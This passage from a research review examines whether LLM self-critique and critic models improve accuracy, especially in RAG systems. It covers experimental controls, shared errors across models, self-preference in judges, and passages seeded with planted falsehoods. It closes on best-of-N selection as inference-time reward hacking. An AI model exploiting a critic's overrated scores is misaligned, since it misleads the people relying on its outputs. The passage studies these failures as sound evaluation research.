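If the rates are the same in every round, as *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes, repeated revision moves accuracy towards the break-even point, f/(f + b), from above or below. With the rates in the first example, the 80% system would slowly rise to 83%, and the 90% system would fall to it.

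### When the answer key decides when to stop

Several early papers reported large gains from self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that some of these gains depended on access to the correct answers. After each round, the earlier methods compared the model's answer with the answer key, which isn't available in actual use, and stopped revising once the answer was right. A correct answer could therefore never be revised into a wrong one, so the break rate was zero and accuracy couldn't fall.

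Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of revision with and without the answer key. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again, for up to two rounds. They used questions from CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA, which the models answered from memory, without passages.

| Test | Model (2023) | First answer | Revised, stopping when right | Revised twice without the key |
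|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| CommonSenseQA | GPT-3.5 | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| CommonSenseQA | GPT-4 | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4 | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The gains with the answer key prove little about the critique. This is clearest on CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options. A program could replace each of GPT-3.5's wrong answers with a random option it hasn't tried, and stop when the key confirms the answer. Two rounds would fix half of the wrong answers on average and raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached by reviewing its work.

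The losses without the answer key also call for caution. GPT-4's results come from 200 questions per test, and only 100 for HotpotQA. GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonSenseQA was probably due in large part to the prompt, which told it to find problems with its answer and so implied that there were some. One round of revision lowered Llama 2 70B's accuracy on GSM8K from 62.0% to 43.5% with one prompt, but only to 58.0% with a prompt that asked it to verify whether the answer was correct. However, none of the three prompts tested on GPT-4 Turbo raised its accuracy on GSM8K or CommonSenseQA, and even the mildest lowered its GSM8K accuracy by half a percentage point.

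Totals like these also don't determine the fix and break rates. In the first round on GSM8K, GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Only 9 answers had been wrong, so, as Reitich points out, revision may have fixed 0 to 9 of them and broken 8 to 17 others. Finding the rates requires recording the result for each question before and after revision.

### Extra calls and better instructions

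Revision takes extra model calls, and a developer could use those calls in other ways. One is self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer wins. Huang and colleagues compared it with multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. With three copies of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the results were:

| Responses per question | Debate | Voting |
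|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

A single answer scored 76.7%. The original paper on debate compared it with voting over three answers, and debate looks slightly better than that baseline. When both methods use the same number of responses, debate scores 2 to 5 points lower than voting. One round of self-correction also takes three calls, after which a later version of GPT-3.5 scored 75.1%.

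A better first prompt can also make a gain disappear. Self-Refine, a method that Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, has one model write an answer, criticise it and revise it, repeatedly if needed. One of its tests asked for text containing 20 to 30 given words and scored the share that appeared. The published scores were 44.0 before revision and 67.0 after, and Huang and colleagues got 53.0 and 61.1 when they repeated the test with a newer model. The first prompt had not clearly asked for every word, but the feedback step looked for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues added one sentence to the first prompt asking for all of the words, the first answers scored 81.8, and revising them with Self-Refine lowered the score to 75.1.

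### Was the first answer the best available?

Kamoi and colleagues turned this objection into a general test in their 2024 survey. To show that a model can correct itself, a study should start from the "best-possible" initial response, one the model wrote with all the help available to the correction step. For example, if the critic can search the web, the writer should be able to as well, and if the researchers train the critic, they should also train the writer.

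Many earlier studies gave the model more help with the revision than with the first draft. In some tasks, Self-Refine gave the model poor or even wrong examples for its first answer and good ones for the revision. RARR searches the web only after another model has written the passage. Kamoi and colleagues accept that such methods may still produce better final text than other methods do. But comparing that text with the unaided draft can't show that the correction step was needed, because the extra evidence might have helped just as much in the first prompt.

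In work up to May 2024, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticise itself improves its best first answers on general tasks. They make an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as writing lists, which Chain-of-Verification breaks into separate questions. Training on large amounts of feedback also helped, as did reliable feedback from outside the model, such as the results of running a program against its tests.

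They attribute the difficulty to the feedback, because models can usually revise an answer well when given a correct account of what is wrong but are poor at producing that account themselves. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) gives a more recent example. Most of the models it tested judged their own answers correctly 60% to 80% of the time, yet with a single self-verification call, revision corrected fewer answers than it made wrong.

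Reading retrieved passages does not guarantee a RAG critic reliable outside feedback. Running a test suite shows whether a program passes, but a retrieved page may be outdated, irrelevant, or already used by the writer. Searching again after the draft is more promising because, as Kamoi and colleagues note, a draft can suggest queries that would have been hard to write before it existed. FVA-RAG's search for counter-evidence is based on this idea.

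### Studies in which self-correction worked

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) disagree with Huang and colleagues. In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, they attribute the earlier failures to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, and to prompts such as "find problems". They set the temperature to zero and removed any wording that might hint at whether the answer was right.

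| Model (2024) | Before revision | After, "find problems" prompt | After, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.1 | 80.5 | 89.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 74.8 |

These figures are averages over up to six tests. The argument about prompts is convincing because a change of wording alone made a difference of about 7 to 13 points for three of the four models. Temperature explains less, since Huang and colleagues had already used a temperature of zero for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and both still got worse.

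The gains with neutral prompts are small, at 0.6 to 1.1 points. Liu and colleagues report them as statistically significant but give no error bars, and they compare revision with a single answer, not with voting. GPT-3.5's gains were also very uneven, at 16 points on HotpotQA and 0.08 points on CommonSenseQA, or about one question in 1,221.

An experiment by Kamoi and colleagues supports their test. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on CommonSenseQA when the first prompt didn't ask for reasoning, and 75.92% after a revision step that asked it to give reasons before its verdict. But when the first prompt asked for reasoning, the model scored 75.92% without any revision.

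In 2026, Stav and colleagues found much larger gains on puzzles where a model can check its answer. Their clearest case is SAT, where the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. A solution is easy to check by substituting it into the formula. Revision raised Mistral Large's score from 34.6% to 65.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it hardly ever changed a right answer to a wrong one. These results are consistent with the survey, which had already made an exception for tasks of this kind.

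The study's results on expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam are harder to interpret as self-correction. DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5% to 20.0%, a statistically significant gain. The published breakdown implies that it fixed 17% of its wrong answers and broke 63% of its right ones, so its score rose only because it had so few right answers to lose. If each question had five options, random guessing would also score 20%. The study doesn't compare the critique with random changes or voting, either of which would have helped to show whether the critique caused the gain.

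Some apparent gains don't involve a change of answer. A scoring program extracts the final answer from the model's text and marks the response wrong if it can't extract one. If a first response runs out of space before it reaches "Bern" and the revised one ends with "Bern", accuracy rises, although the model might have answered "Bern" the first time with more space. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separates such cases from those in which the program could extract both answers. In 12 combinations of model and task in which many first answers couldn't be extracted, formatting accounted for more of the change in accuracy than real changes of answer did. On the same models and tasks, revision seemed to improve accuracy under one set of prompts and reduce it under another.

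Chen and colleagues then made the models state a readable answer based on the reasoning they had already written. This removed a median of 71% of the effect that formatting seemed to explain. Some of the remaining effect may therefore be genuine. RAG studies that use exact match have the same problem, because a critic that shortens "The capital is Bern" to "Bern" changes the score from wrong to right without changing the answer.

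### Models that check themselves while thinking

Most of the negative results come from models that answered more or less directly. Many models released since late 2024 first write a long chain of reasoning, in which they often recheck steps. A separate round of self-critique might add less to these models, or it might work better because they have learned to check.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) inserted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of small open models and let them continue. On GSM8K, three models based on DeepSeek-R1 gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though the mistake remained in the visible reasoning. Qwen3 4B more often corrected the mistake openly.

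The models rarely recovered from their own errors in this way. When they reasoned without interference and reached a wrong conclusion on GSM8K, they gave the right final answer only about 5% to 11% of the time, according to the published figures. This measure leaves out errors that a model corrected before reaching a conclusion, so it understates how much reasoning models correct themselves. Still, it shows that a model's ability to find planted errors is a poor guide to its ability to find its own, so a critic tested only on artificially damaged answers could look better than it is.

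Both experiments used maths, in which a model can recalculate. Critique may help less on factual questions, because rereading an answer doesn't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a closing date. The closest test is again Stav and colleagues' on Humanity's Last Exam, which mixes expert knowledge with reasoning. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from 2025, rose from 34.2% to 35.4%. These percentages are consistent with 17 wrong answers corrected and 15 correct answers made wrong among 161 questions, a result compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 8.

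Chen and colleagues also tested two large models from 2026, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, on maths and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Revision seemed to raise accuracy by up to 27.5 points. But among questions with a readable answer both before and after revision, the net change in accuracy was exactly zero in all five combinations of model and test. Chen and colleagues say this part of their study has less statistical power than the rest.

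These results narrow the dispute but don't settle it. Self-correction can work when a model can check the answer against explicit rules, but it can do harm when the prompt is leading. For reasoning models on factual questions, the results so far give little reason to expect much from rechecking the same information, but they are too few to rule out a modest gain. None of these experiments tested a current reasoning model rereading a draft alongside retrieved passages, which is the case that matters most for RAG.

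### Controls for a RAG system

A hypothetical system answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly. A developer adds a critic that flags doubtful drafts. For each flagged draft, the system searches again and rewrites the answer using the new passages and the critic's comments. Accuracy rises 4.4 points, to 84.4%. The gain could come from the critic's choice of drafts, its comments, the new passages, the extra calls or the instructions. Each control in the table keeps some of these and removes others.

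| Version (invented results) | Accuracy | What the comparison rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 80.0% | – |
| Draft with the critic's criteria in the first prompt | 81.0% | The gain came from clearer instructions |
| Several drafts and a vote, with as many model calls as the full system | 81.5% | The gain came from extra computation |
| Rewrite of flagged drafts, with no comments and no new search | 80.6% | Any second attempt would have done as well |
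| Second search for the flagged questions, then a new answer with no comments | 83.4% | The gain came from the new passages |
| Random verdicts, with everything else unchanged | 80.8% | It didn't matter which drafts the system revised |
| Full system | 84.4% | – |

In this example, the critic is good at choosing which drafts need work, since choosing them at random loses most of the gain. Its comments contribute at most 1 point, because a new answer from the same passages does nearly as well without them. The developer could remove the comments and make fewer calls. A version that searches twice for every question is also worth testing. If it also scored about 84%, the critic would be reducing the number of searches without making answers more accurate.

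The first prompt should contain everything the critic checks for, including the required format and any instruction to use only the retrieved passages. The developer should put as much effort into it as into the critic's prompt. Kamoi and colleagues apply the same standard to negative results, so a study that finds no benefit should have given the critic a good prompt.

A system with a critic should be compared with a baseline that uses the same amount of computation. Matching the number of calls is only a rough way to do this, since one call may use far more text than another. For reasoning models, the comparison should count the tokens used for thinking, and another useful control is giving the writer the critic's share of tokens for additional thinking. MetaRAG makes about 15 calls per question, so it would have to beat a vote over about 15 drafts as well as a single draft. Voting works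 for short answers. For reports, a developer can generate several drafts and choose one with a simple scoring rule, or rewrite the draft without a critique.

Researchers have used controls like these outside RAG. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) compared revision after a critique with revision without one, and with the best of eight new answers. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) removed the critic but kept the model that revises. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), a study of agents on multi-step tasks, attempts guided by a trained critic gained substantially more reward than the same number of new attempts without a critic.

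The control has to search as often as the full system and give the generator as many passages. If the critic writes its queries from the draft, the control should do so as well and then answer the question from scratch. Otherwise, a gain from better queries could be credited to the critique. In Corrective RAG, for example, some of the gain may have come from the added web text rather than the critic.

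The simplest way to test whether the critique caused the gain is to shuffle the critic's verdicts among the questions, which keeps the number of flags the same but breaks their connection with the drafts. In the invented system, the real critic flags 60% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the right ones, or 20% of all drafts. Revision fixes 40% of the wrong drafts it receives and breaks 5% of the right ones. The fix rate is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 and the break rate is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, which gives the 4.4-point gain. Shuffled verdicts flag 20% of each group, so the rates become 0.08 and 0.01 and the gain falls to 0.8 points. The critic's judgment adds the other 3.6 points. This calculation assumes that revision fixes and breaks drafts at the same rates whether or not the critic would have flagged them. Running the test doesn't require that assumption, because it measures the gain directly.

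**Repeated runs.** If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, answering again will fix 60% of its wrong answers to that question and break 40% of its right ones. In a single run, this can look like correction. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't fully solve the problem, since Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers still varied a lot. Running every version several times shows how much of the difference between versions comes from this variation. If the critic needed training, the developer should repeat the training too.

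**Paired tests.** All versions should answer the same questions, so that the developer can compare them question by question. McNemar's test, which Stav and colleagues use, counts only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two versions were equally accurate, each should be right on about half of these. A gain of 2 points on 1,000 questions could come from correcting 20 wrong answers and spoiling no right ones, which would almost never happen by chance. It could also come from correcting 120 and spoiling 100, and a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in five.

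The test should compare the full system with the best control, not just with the draft. Suppose only the full system is right on 45 questions, and only the version without comments is right on 35. That is the 1-point advantage in the table, but if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 30% of the time. Even a significant result doesn't show what caused the gain if the systems differ in several ways. FVA-RAG's lead over the imitation of Self-RAG is very unlikely to be luck, but the two systems differed in their searches and prompts as well as their critics.

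## Errors the critic cannot detect

Shuffling a critic's verdicts shows how much its choice of which drafts to revise contributes, but not which errors it never flags. In the invented system with 1,000 questions, the critic let 80 of the 200 wrong drafts pass without revision. The remedy depends on why the critic missed them. A model checking its own draft may fail to apply knowledge it has. The critic may have learned the same false information as the model that wrote the draft. Or the retrieved passages may be outdated, false or incomplete, so that a wrong answer agrees with everything the critic can read.

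### Knowledge the model does not apply

In an example from Chain-of-Verification, a model listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, although it gave her birthplace correctly when asked. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured how common such lapses are by putting the same mistake in two places. In one version, the model's own reply already contains a wrong statement, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model continues from there. In the other, the wrong statement is part of the user's message and the model starts a new reply. A model that corrects the mistake only when it comes from the user had the knowledge it needed and didn't apply it. The measure is

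blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after a mistake in the model's own text) / (accuracy after the same mistake in the user's message).

It is 0 if the position makes no difference, and 1 if the model never recovers from a mistake in its own text.

| Test (accuracy, %) | Mistake in own text | Mistake in user's message | Own text, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 49.9 | 91.0 | 95.7 |
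| 1,313 school maths problems, planted reasoning errors | 18.3 | 88.1 | 79.6 |
| 448 harder maths problems, errors from real model answers | 20.0 | 62.0 | 50.4 |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models in 2025 for which testers could write the start of a reply.

Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" helped less. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common collections of example answers, the typical example contains no words that signal a correction, while in two collections written by reasoning models it contains 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two raised its accuracy on school maths problems with errors planted in its own answers from 1.9% to 36.3%.

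Every item in these tests contained a mistake, so they can't measure how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a right answer. That could matter a lot, since the critical prompts that Yang and colleagues tested raised the break rate as well as the fix rate. The two positions also differ in more than authorship, because a model may stop after finishing its own answer, whereas a user's message always calls for a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate this effect from that of authorship.

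Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. A 70B Llama model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 recovered from 91.6% of the school maths mistakes in its own text and 88.9% of those in the user's message. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how current reasoning models perform.

It is also a poor guide to the mistakes that models make unprompted. Tsui collected errors that three small models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. This is a lower bound, since the models may have had the knowledge to catch more of their own errors. But the small effect of presenting the errors as a user's suggests that an unused ability to correct explains only a minority of natural errors in small models.

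### Whether a fresh session helps

A critic in a RAG system usually receives the draft in a new prompt, so any mistake appears in a user message. Some systems ask the model to review its draft in the same conversation where it wrote it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared such reviews with reviews in a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors.

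| Review | What the model could see | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, once | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, twice | The conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session | The original request and the text | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session | The text only | 27.1% | 28.6% |

A fresh session with only the text did better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but its lead over a single review in the same session could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper claimed a clear advantage over all three alternatives. Song later found that this claim rested on one of three runs, and excluded another run because 92% of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. If Song had kept that run, all three advantages would have remained significant.

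Even the surviving result is confounded by language, because the reviews in fresh sessions were in English and the others were in Korean. A developer who has already run one review and wants another has some reason to run it in a fresh session, but these results are not good evidence that reviewing in a fresh session catches more errors than asking once in the old one.

### Beliefs the critic shares

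A fresh context can't help a model catch a mistake it would repeat. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then check their own answers in a fresh context. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Each model also checked the other five models' wrong answers, without being told which model wrote them, and was more likely to accept its own. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's mistakes were, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a checker's own mistakes. At those odds, a checker that accepted 60% of comparable mistakes by other models would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

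Hiding the draft from the checker, as Chain-of-Verification does, helped little here. When the models answered again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same answer or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. A narrower check worked somewhat better. The model identified a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones.

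These rates probably don't carry over to text. Jin and colleagues found that wrong answers passed 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical tests than on general ones.

A shared belief does much more damage than an ordinary lapse of attention. Suppose that 10% of the claims in a system's drafts are false, and that the system corrects every false claim the critic flags. If the critic misses 20% of them independently of why the writer made them, 2% of all claims remain false. Now suppose that the critic shares the writer's false belief in half of the cases and misses all of those. Five of the ten percentage points pass untouched, 20% of the other five adds one more, and 6% of all claims remain false. In general, with an error rate e, a share s of errors that come from shared beliefs, and a miss rate m on the rest,

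errors remaining = e · (s + (1 − s) · m).

Halving the critic's miss rate on the other errors to 10% lowers the total only from 6% to 5.5%. Adding a second critic instead, with the same false beliefs but otherwise independent misses, lowers it to 5.2%. Replacing the critic with an equally careful one that shares only a quarter of the writer's false beliefs lowers it to 4%.

The example also shows how a test can overstate how many errors a critic catches. If a developer planted random errors that neither model had learned as fact, the critic would catch 80% of them, but in use it would catch only 40% of the writer's errors.

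### How much models err together

Choosing another company's model as the critic reduces s only if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%, though models that err independently could also exceed that, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

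Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2.2 percentage points in the first dataset and 6.6 in the second. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies and architectures. A developer would naturally choose the two best models available, but those are likely to share more errors.

Later evidence supports this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models choose the better of two answers and measured the correlation between their mistakes, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the mistakes always coincide. The correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models, but only 0.07 between a frontier model and an open one. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, and the contrast between frontier and open models was less consistent on a second dataset.

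*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult patient cases. Most of the systems chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases. The benchmark collects cases on which such systems fail, so such shared errors would be less common with ordinary patients.

Part of the apparent agreement comes from the tests. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) found that the pattern in several models' errors on 500 multiple-choice questions came largely from a preference for certain answer letters, and mostly disappeared after the options were rotated. A faulty answer key can also make correct answers look like shared mistakes. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) is the closest of these studies to RAG, as it tested systems from six labs on 41 questions whose evidence was hard to find. Under the original grading, the correlation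 between systems averaged 0.43, and a majority of the six failed 47% of the questions that at least one of them failed. A provisional regrading cut these figures to 0.21 and 14%. The systems still tended to fail together, but the extent depended heavily on the grader.

In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families gave the same answer and were marked wrong on 6 of 198 hard science questions and none of 530 maths problems. Two of the six answers were correct but in a format the grader rejected. On each of the other four questions, the models had all adopted the same mistaken convention or shortcut. Any check based on agreement among these models would therefore have accepted wrong answers to about 2% of the science questions, however many times the system repeated it.

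### Whether judges favour their own model's answers

Errors that two models share can look like a model's preference for its own output. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, and the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially some from the same company. This can happen without any such preference, because a wrong answer will match a key that contains the same error.

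*Eval-Pair Matrix* was designed to separate a judge's leniency towards its own model from differences between the answers it judges. It starts from 300 questions with human-written answers and source passages. For each question, a model picked one fact on which the answer depends and rewrote every passage that stated it, so that they all supported the same false value. In one case, it changed the rise in attendance at US women's professional basketball games in Caitlin Clark's first season from 48% to 35%. Of the 300 alterations, 275 passed all five checks, including a check for any remaining trace of the true value.

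GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then answered the questions from the altered passages, giving 897 usable answers. The same three models judged every answer, giving 2,683 verdicts in total. They saw only the question, the answer and the original passages, not what had been changed or who had written the answer. An answer that repeats the planted value contains a known error, whatever its style, because the original passages contradict that value. The table shows how many of the answers with the planted error each judge flagged, for the 275 validated questions. The last column is calculated from the others.

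| Writer | GPT as judge | Grok as judge | Gemini as judge | Writer's own model minus the average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 78.1% | 77.8% | 86.4% | −4.0 |
| Grok | 81.6% | 79.6% | 85.0% | −3.7 |
| Gemini | 83.2% | 85.8% | 90.6% | +6.1 |

GPT flagged 78.1% of its own errors and an average of 82.4% of the other models' errors. GPT may be more lenient towards itself, but the two figures cover different answers, and its own errors may have been harder to spot. Grok also flagged fewer of GPT's errors than of any other model's.

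For each answer, the study subtracts the average verdict of the other two judges from the verdict of the writer's own model, counting a flag as 1 and no flag as 0. This pairing compares the judges on the same answer, along a row, so it removes differences between answers but not between judges. Gemini flagged the most errors in every row, which makes the other two judges look lenient in their own rows and Gemini look harsh in its own. Averaging the three rows cancels these differences, because each judge's verdicts are added once at full weight and subtracted twice at half weight. The row differences of −4.0, −3.7 and +6.1 points average −0.5, and the study's own answer-by-answer calculation gives the same figure, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to +1.7. On average, the judges were about as good at catching planted errors in their own model's answers as in other models' answers.

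The writer's own model still flagged answers that avoided the planted falsehood 4.3 points less often than the other two judges did (interval 2.0 to 6.6). A person reviewed 25 of the flags on such answers and found no genuine false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found some other real error. *Eval-Pair Matrix* attributes the gap to a mismatch between its labels, which concern only the planted falsehood, and the judges' task of flagging any error.

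That explanation doesn't fully exclude leniency. If the other judges' extra flags were right, the writer's own model missed real errors in its answers. The reviewer found no missed errors in 31 unflagged answers, but if 4.3% of such answers contained one, a sample of 31 would show none about a quarter of the time. So the study gives good evidence that the model doesn't generally fail to catch contradictions in its own answers, but it could still be lenient to a smaller degree.

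*Eval-Pair Matrix* also cites a 2025 study by Yen-Shan Chen and colleagues, *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Fact-Centric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, which found no significant preference for a model's own answers. Both results concern checks against a text, where a judge can look up the disputed value instead of relying on what it learned in training. Both also concern ordinary answers, not ones that a developer has optimized to score well with a critic. A model may therefore be adequate at checking whether its own drafts are faithful to a text and still be bad at judging whether they are true.

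### Choosing a different model

When a check depends on the critic's knowledge, a critic from a different model family than the solver seems to help. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 open models on nine tests of maths, logic, puzzles and knowledge, without retrieved documents. A model solves a problem repeatedly until a critic accepts a solution. The benefit, which they call verifier gain, is the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the solver's accuracy without a critic.

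Suppose 60% of solutions are right and the critic accepts 90% of them. If it also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of the accepted solutions are right, a gain of 22 points. If it shares many of the solver's mistakes and accepts 70% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 6 points.

Critics from a different model family produced the largest gains in the study, followed by critics from the same family and then self-critique. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own wrong answers, but slightly fewer wrong answers from other families. The strongest of these models also rechecked their work unprompted, Qwen3 in 96% of its answers and DeepSeek in 73%, so another round of checking may find little. Gains were largest for maths and logic, so developers shouldn't expect the same benefit on factual questions.

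Company names are only a rough guide to how different two models are. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by compressing their texts separately and together. Two texts that compress much better together share patterns of wording and structure. After they corrected for how often each character occurs, models with less in common shared fewer wrong answers on ten other tests. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 for the most similar group of pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the texts alone barely predicted shared errors. The result is a correlation, and even the least similar models shared more errors than expected by chance, but a developer could use the method to shortlist critics.

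Open models share few errors with frontier models, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found them less accurate on the same test and warns that adding more independent judges does not always improve a majority vote. Not all errors come from shared beliefs. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that when frontier models checked whether an agent had met a list of requirements, their mistakes varied mostly from model to model. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, was lenient about missing steps in an agent's work but strict about facts and formatting in research reports. The three judges in the Leiden repair study also disagreed widely. When models differ this much in strictness, a second model may catch errors that the first missed, but it will also raise false alarms of its own.

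### Passages that are false or missing

In the invented drug trial, a faithfulness critic passes the March closing date because the date matches the outdated register page. A more accurate critic would pass it more reliably, and a critic from another model family would pass it too.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* shows that current models often copy falsehoods planted in the passages they are given. The models were told to use only the passages and to decline if the evidence was insufficient or inconsistent. Of the 897 answers, 437 (49%) stated the planted falsehood, and all but one of those cited an altered passage. Only 22 answers gave the true value from the model's memory. When judges compared the copied falsehoods with the original passages, they flagged 84.6% of them. A critic inside the system would have had only the altered passages, so a correct comparison would have passed nearly all of the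 copied falsehoods. A judge that received the same passages would then have scored the answers as faithful.

Improving the critic cannot supply the missing information. The trial might have closed in March, or it might have continued until September. If the register page would be the same either way and the system can find nothing else, the critic receives the same input in both cases. It will then give the same verdict on the March date, and that verdict will be wrong in one case. A critic might know the September date from its training, but then the system is relying on the critic's memory, which may contain the same errors as the writer's.

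A critic can miss an error because it never opened the source that would reveal it. Song had fresh sessions review the draft of *Cross-Context Review* itself. One found 15 errors, including two serious contradictions between numbers, but missed that 7 of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. A later session that focused on the references found these. An invented name can be consistent with the rest of a document, and Song suggests that models seldom question citations because they can't check them without outside tools.

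A source can also fail to state something that is true. The first version of Song's paper attributed blind spots of 45.2% and 79.2% to *Self-Correction Bench*, and the second version removed these figures because they do not appear there. Yet dividing the averages that Tsui published gives exactly these percentages for the trivial questions and the school maths problems. The claim that the blind spot grows with difficulty is still doubtful, since the hardest test gives 68%. A critic that looked for the percentages in the source would have rejected them unless it also did the division. VeriScore's annotators met the same problem on a larger scale, since many of their search results were inconclusive.

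Only another search can add the missing evidence, as RARR's search did for peach production. But it can also retrieve a worse page, as in RARR's mistaken correction of a television channel. In Yalavarthi's reproduction of Corrective RAG, the extra Wikipedia search lowered overall accuracy. If the press notice about the trial's extension isn't in any collection the system can search, further searches will keep returning the register page.

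Declining to answer helps when the system can tell that something is missing. SURE-RAG's answers lacked sufficient evidence much less often when it answered only the questions it was most confident about. When a retrieved page is false, the system has no such sign that it should decline. *Eval-Pair Matrix* reports that Grok declined or reported insufficient evidence for 24.7% of the questions and GPT for 5.4%, yet Grok copied the planted falsehood in 47.2% of its answers and GPT in 51.2%. The two models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled test, but most of Grok's extra abstentions were evidently on questions where GPT would not have repeated the falsehood.

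## Overfitting when a critic filters, selects or revises answers

A critic's undetected errors matter more when a system uses its verdicts to choose between answers. Keeping the highest-scoring answer favours good answers, but also answers that the critic overrates. The chosen answer's score will therefore usually be too high, even if the critic's scores are right on average and the model writing the answers was not trained to raise them.

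### Why the winner's score is too high

In best-of-N sampling, a system writes N answers to the same question and keeps the one with the highest score. Let Q be an answer's true quality and E the critic's error, so that the score is S = Q + E. Suppose that Q and E are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16 answers scores 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of a high score. The winner is therefore only 1.25 better than an average answer, and the critic overrates it by the other 1.25. In general,

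gain in quality = gain in score · var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E)).

| Answers to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's quality if the critic made no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The critic's errors average zero over all the answers, but the answers with the highest scores tend to be ones it scored too high. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

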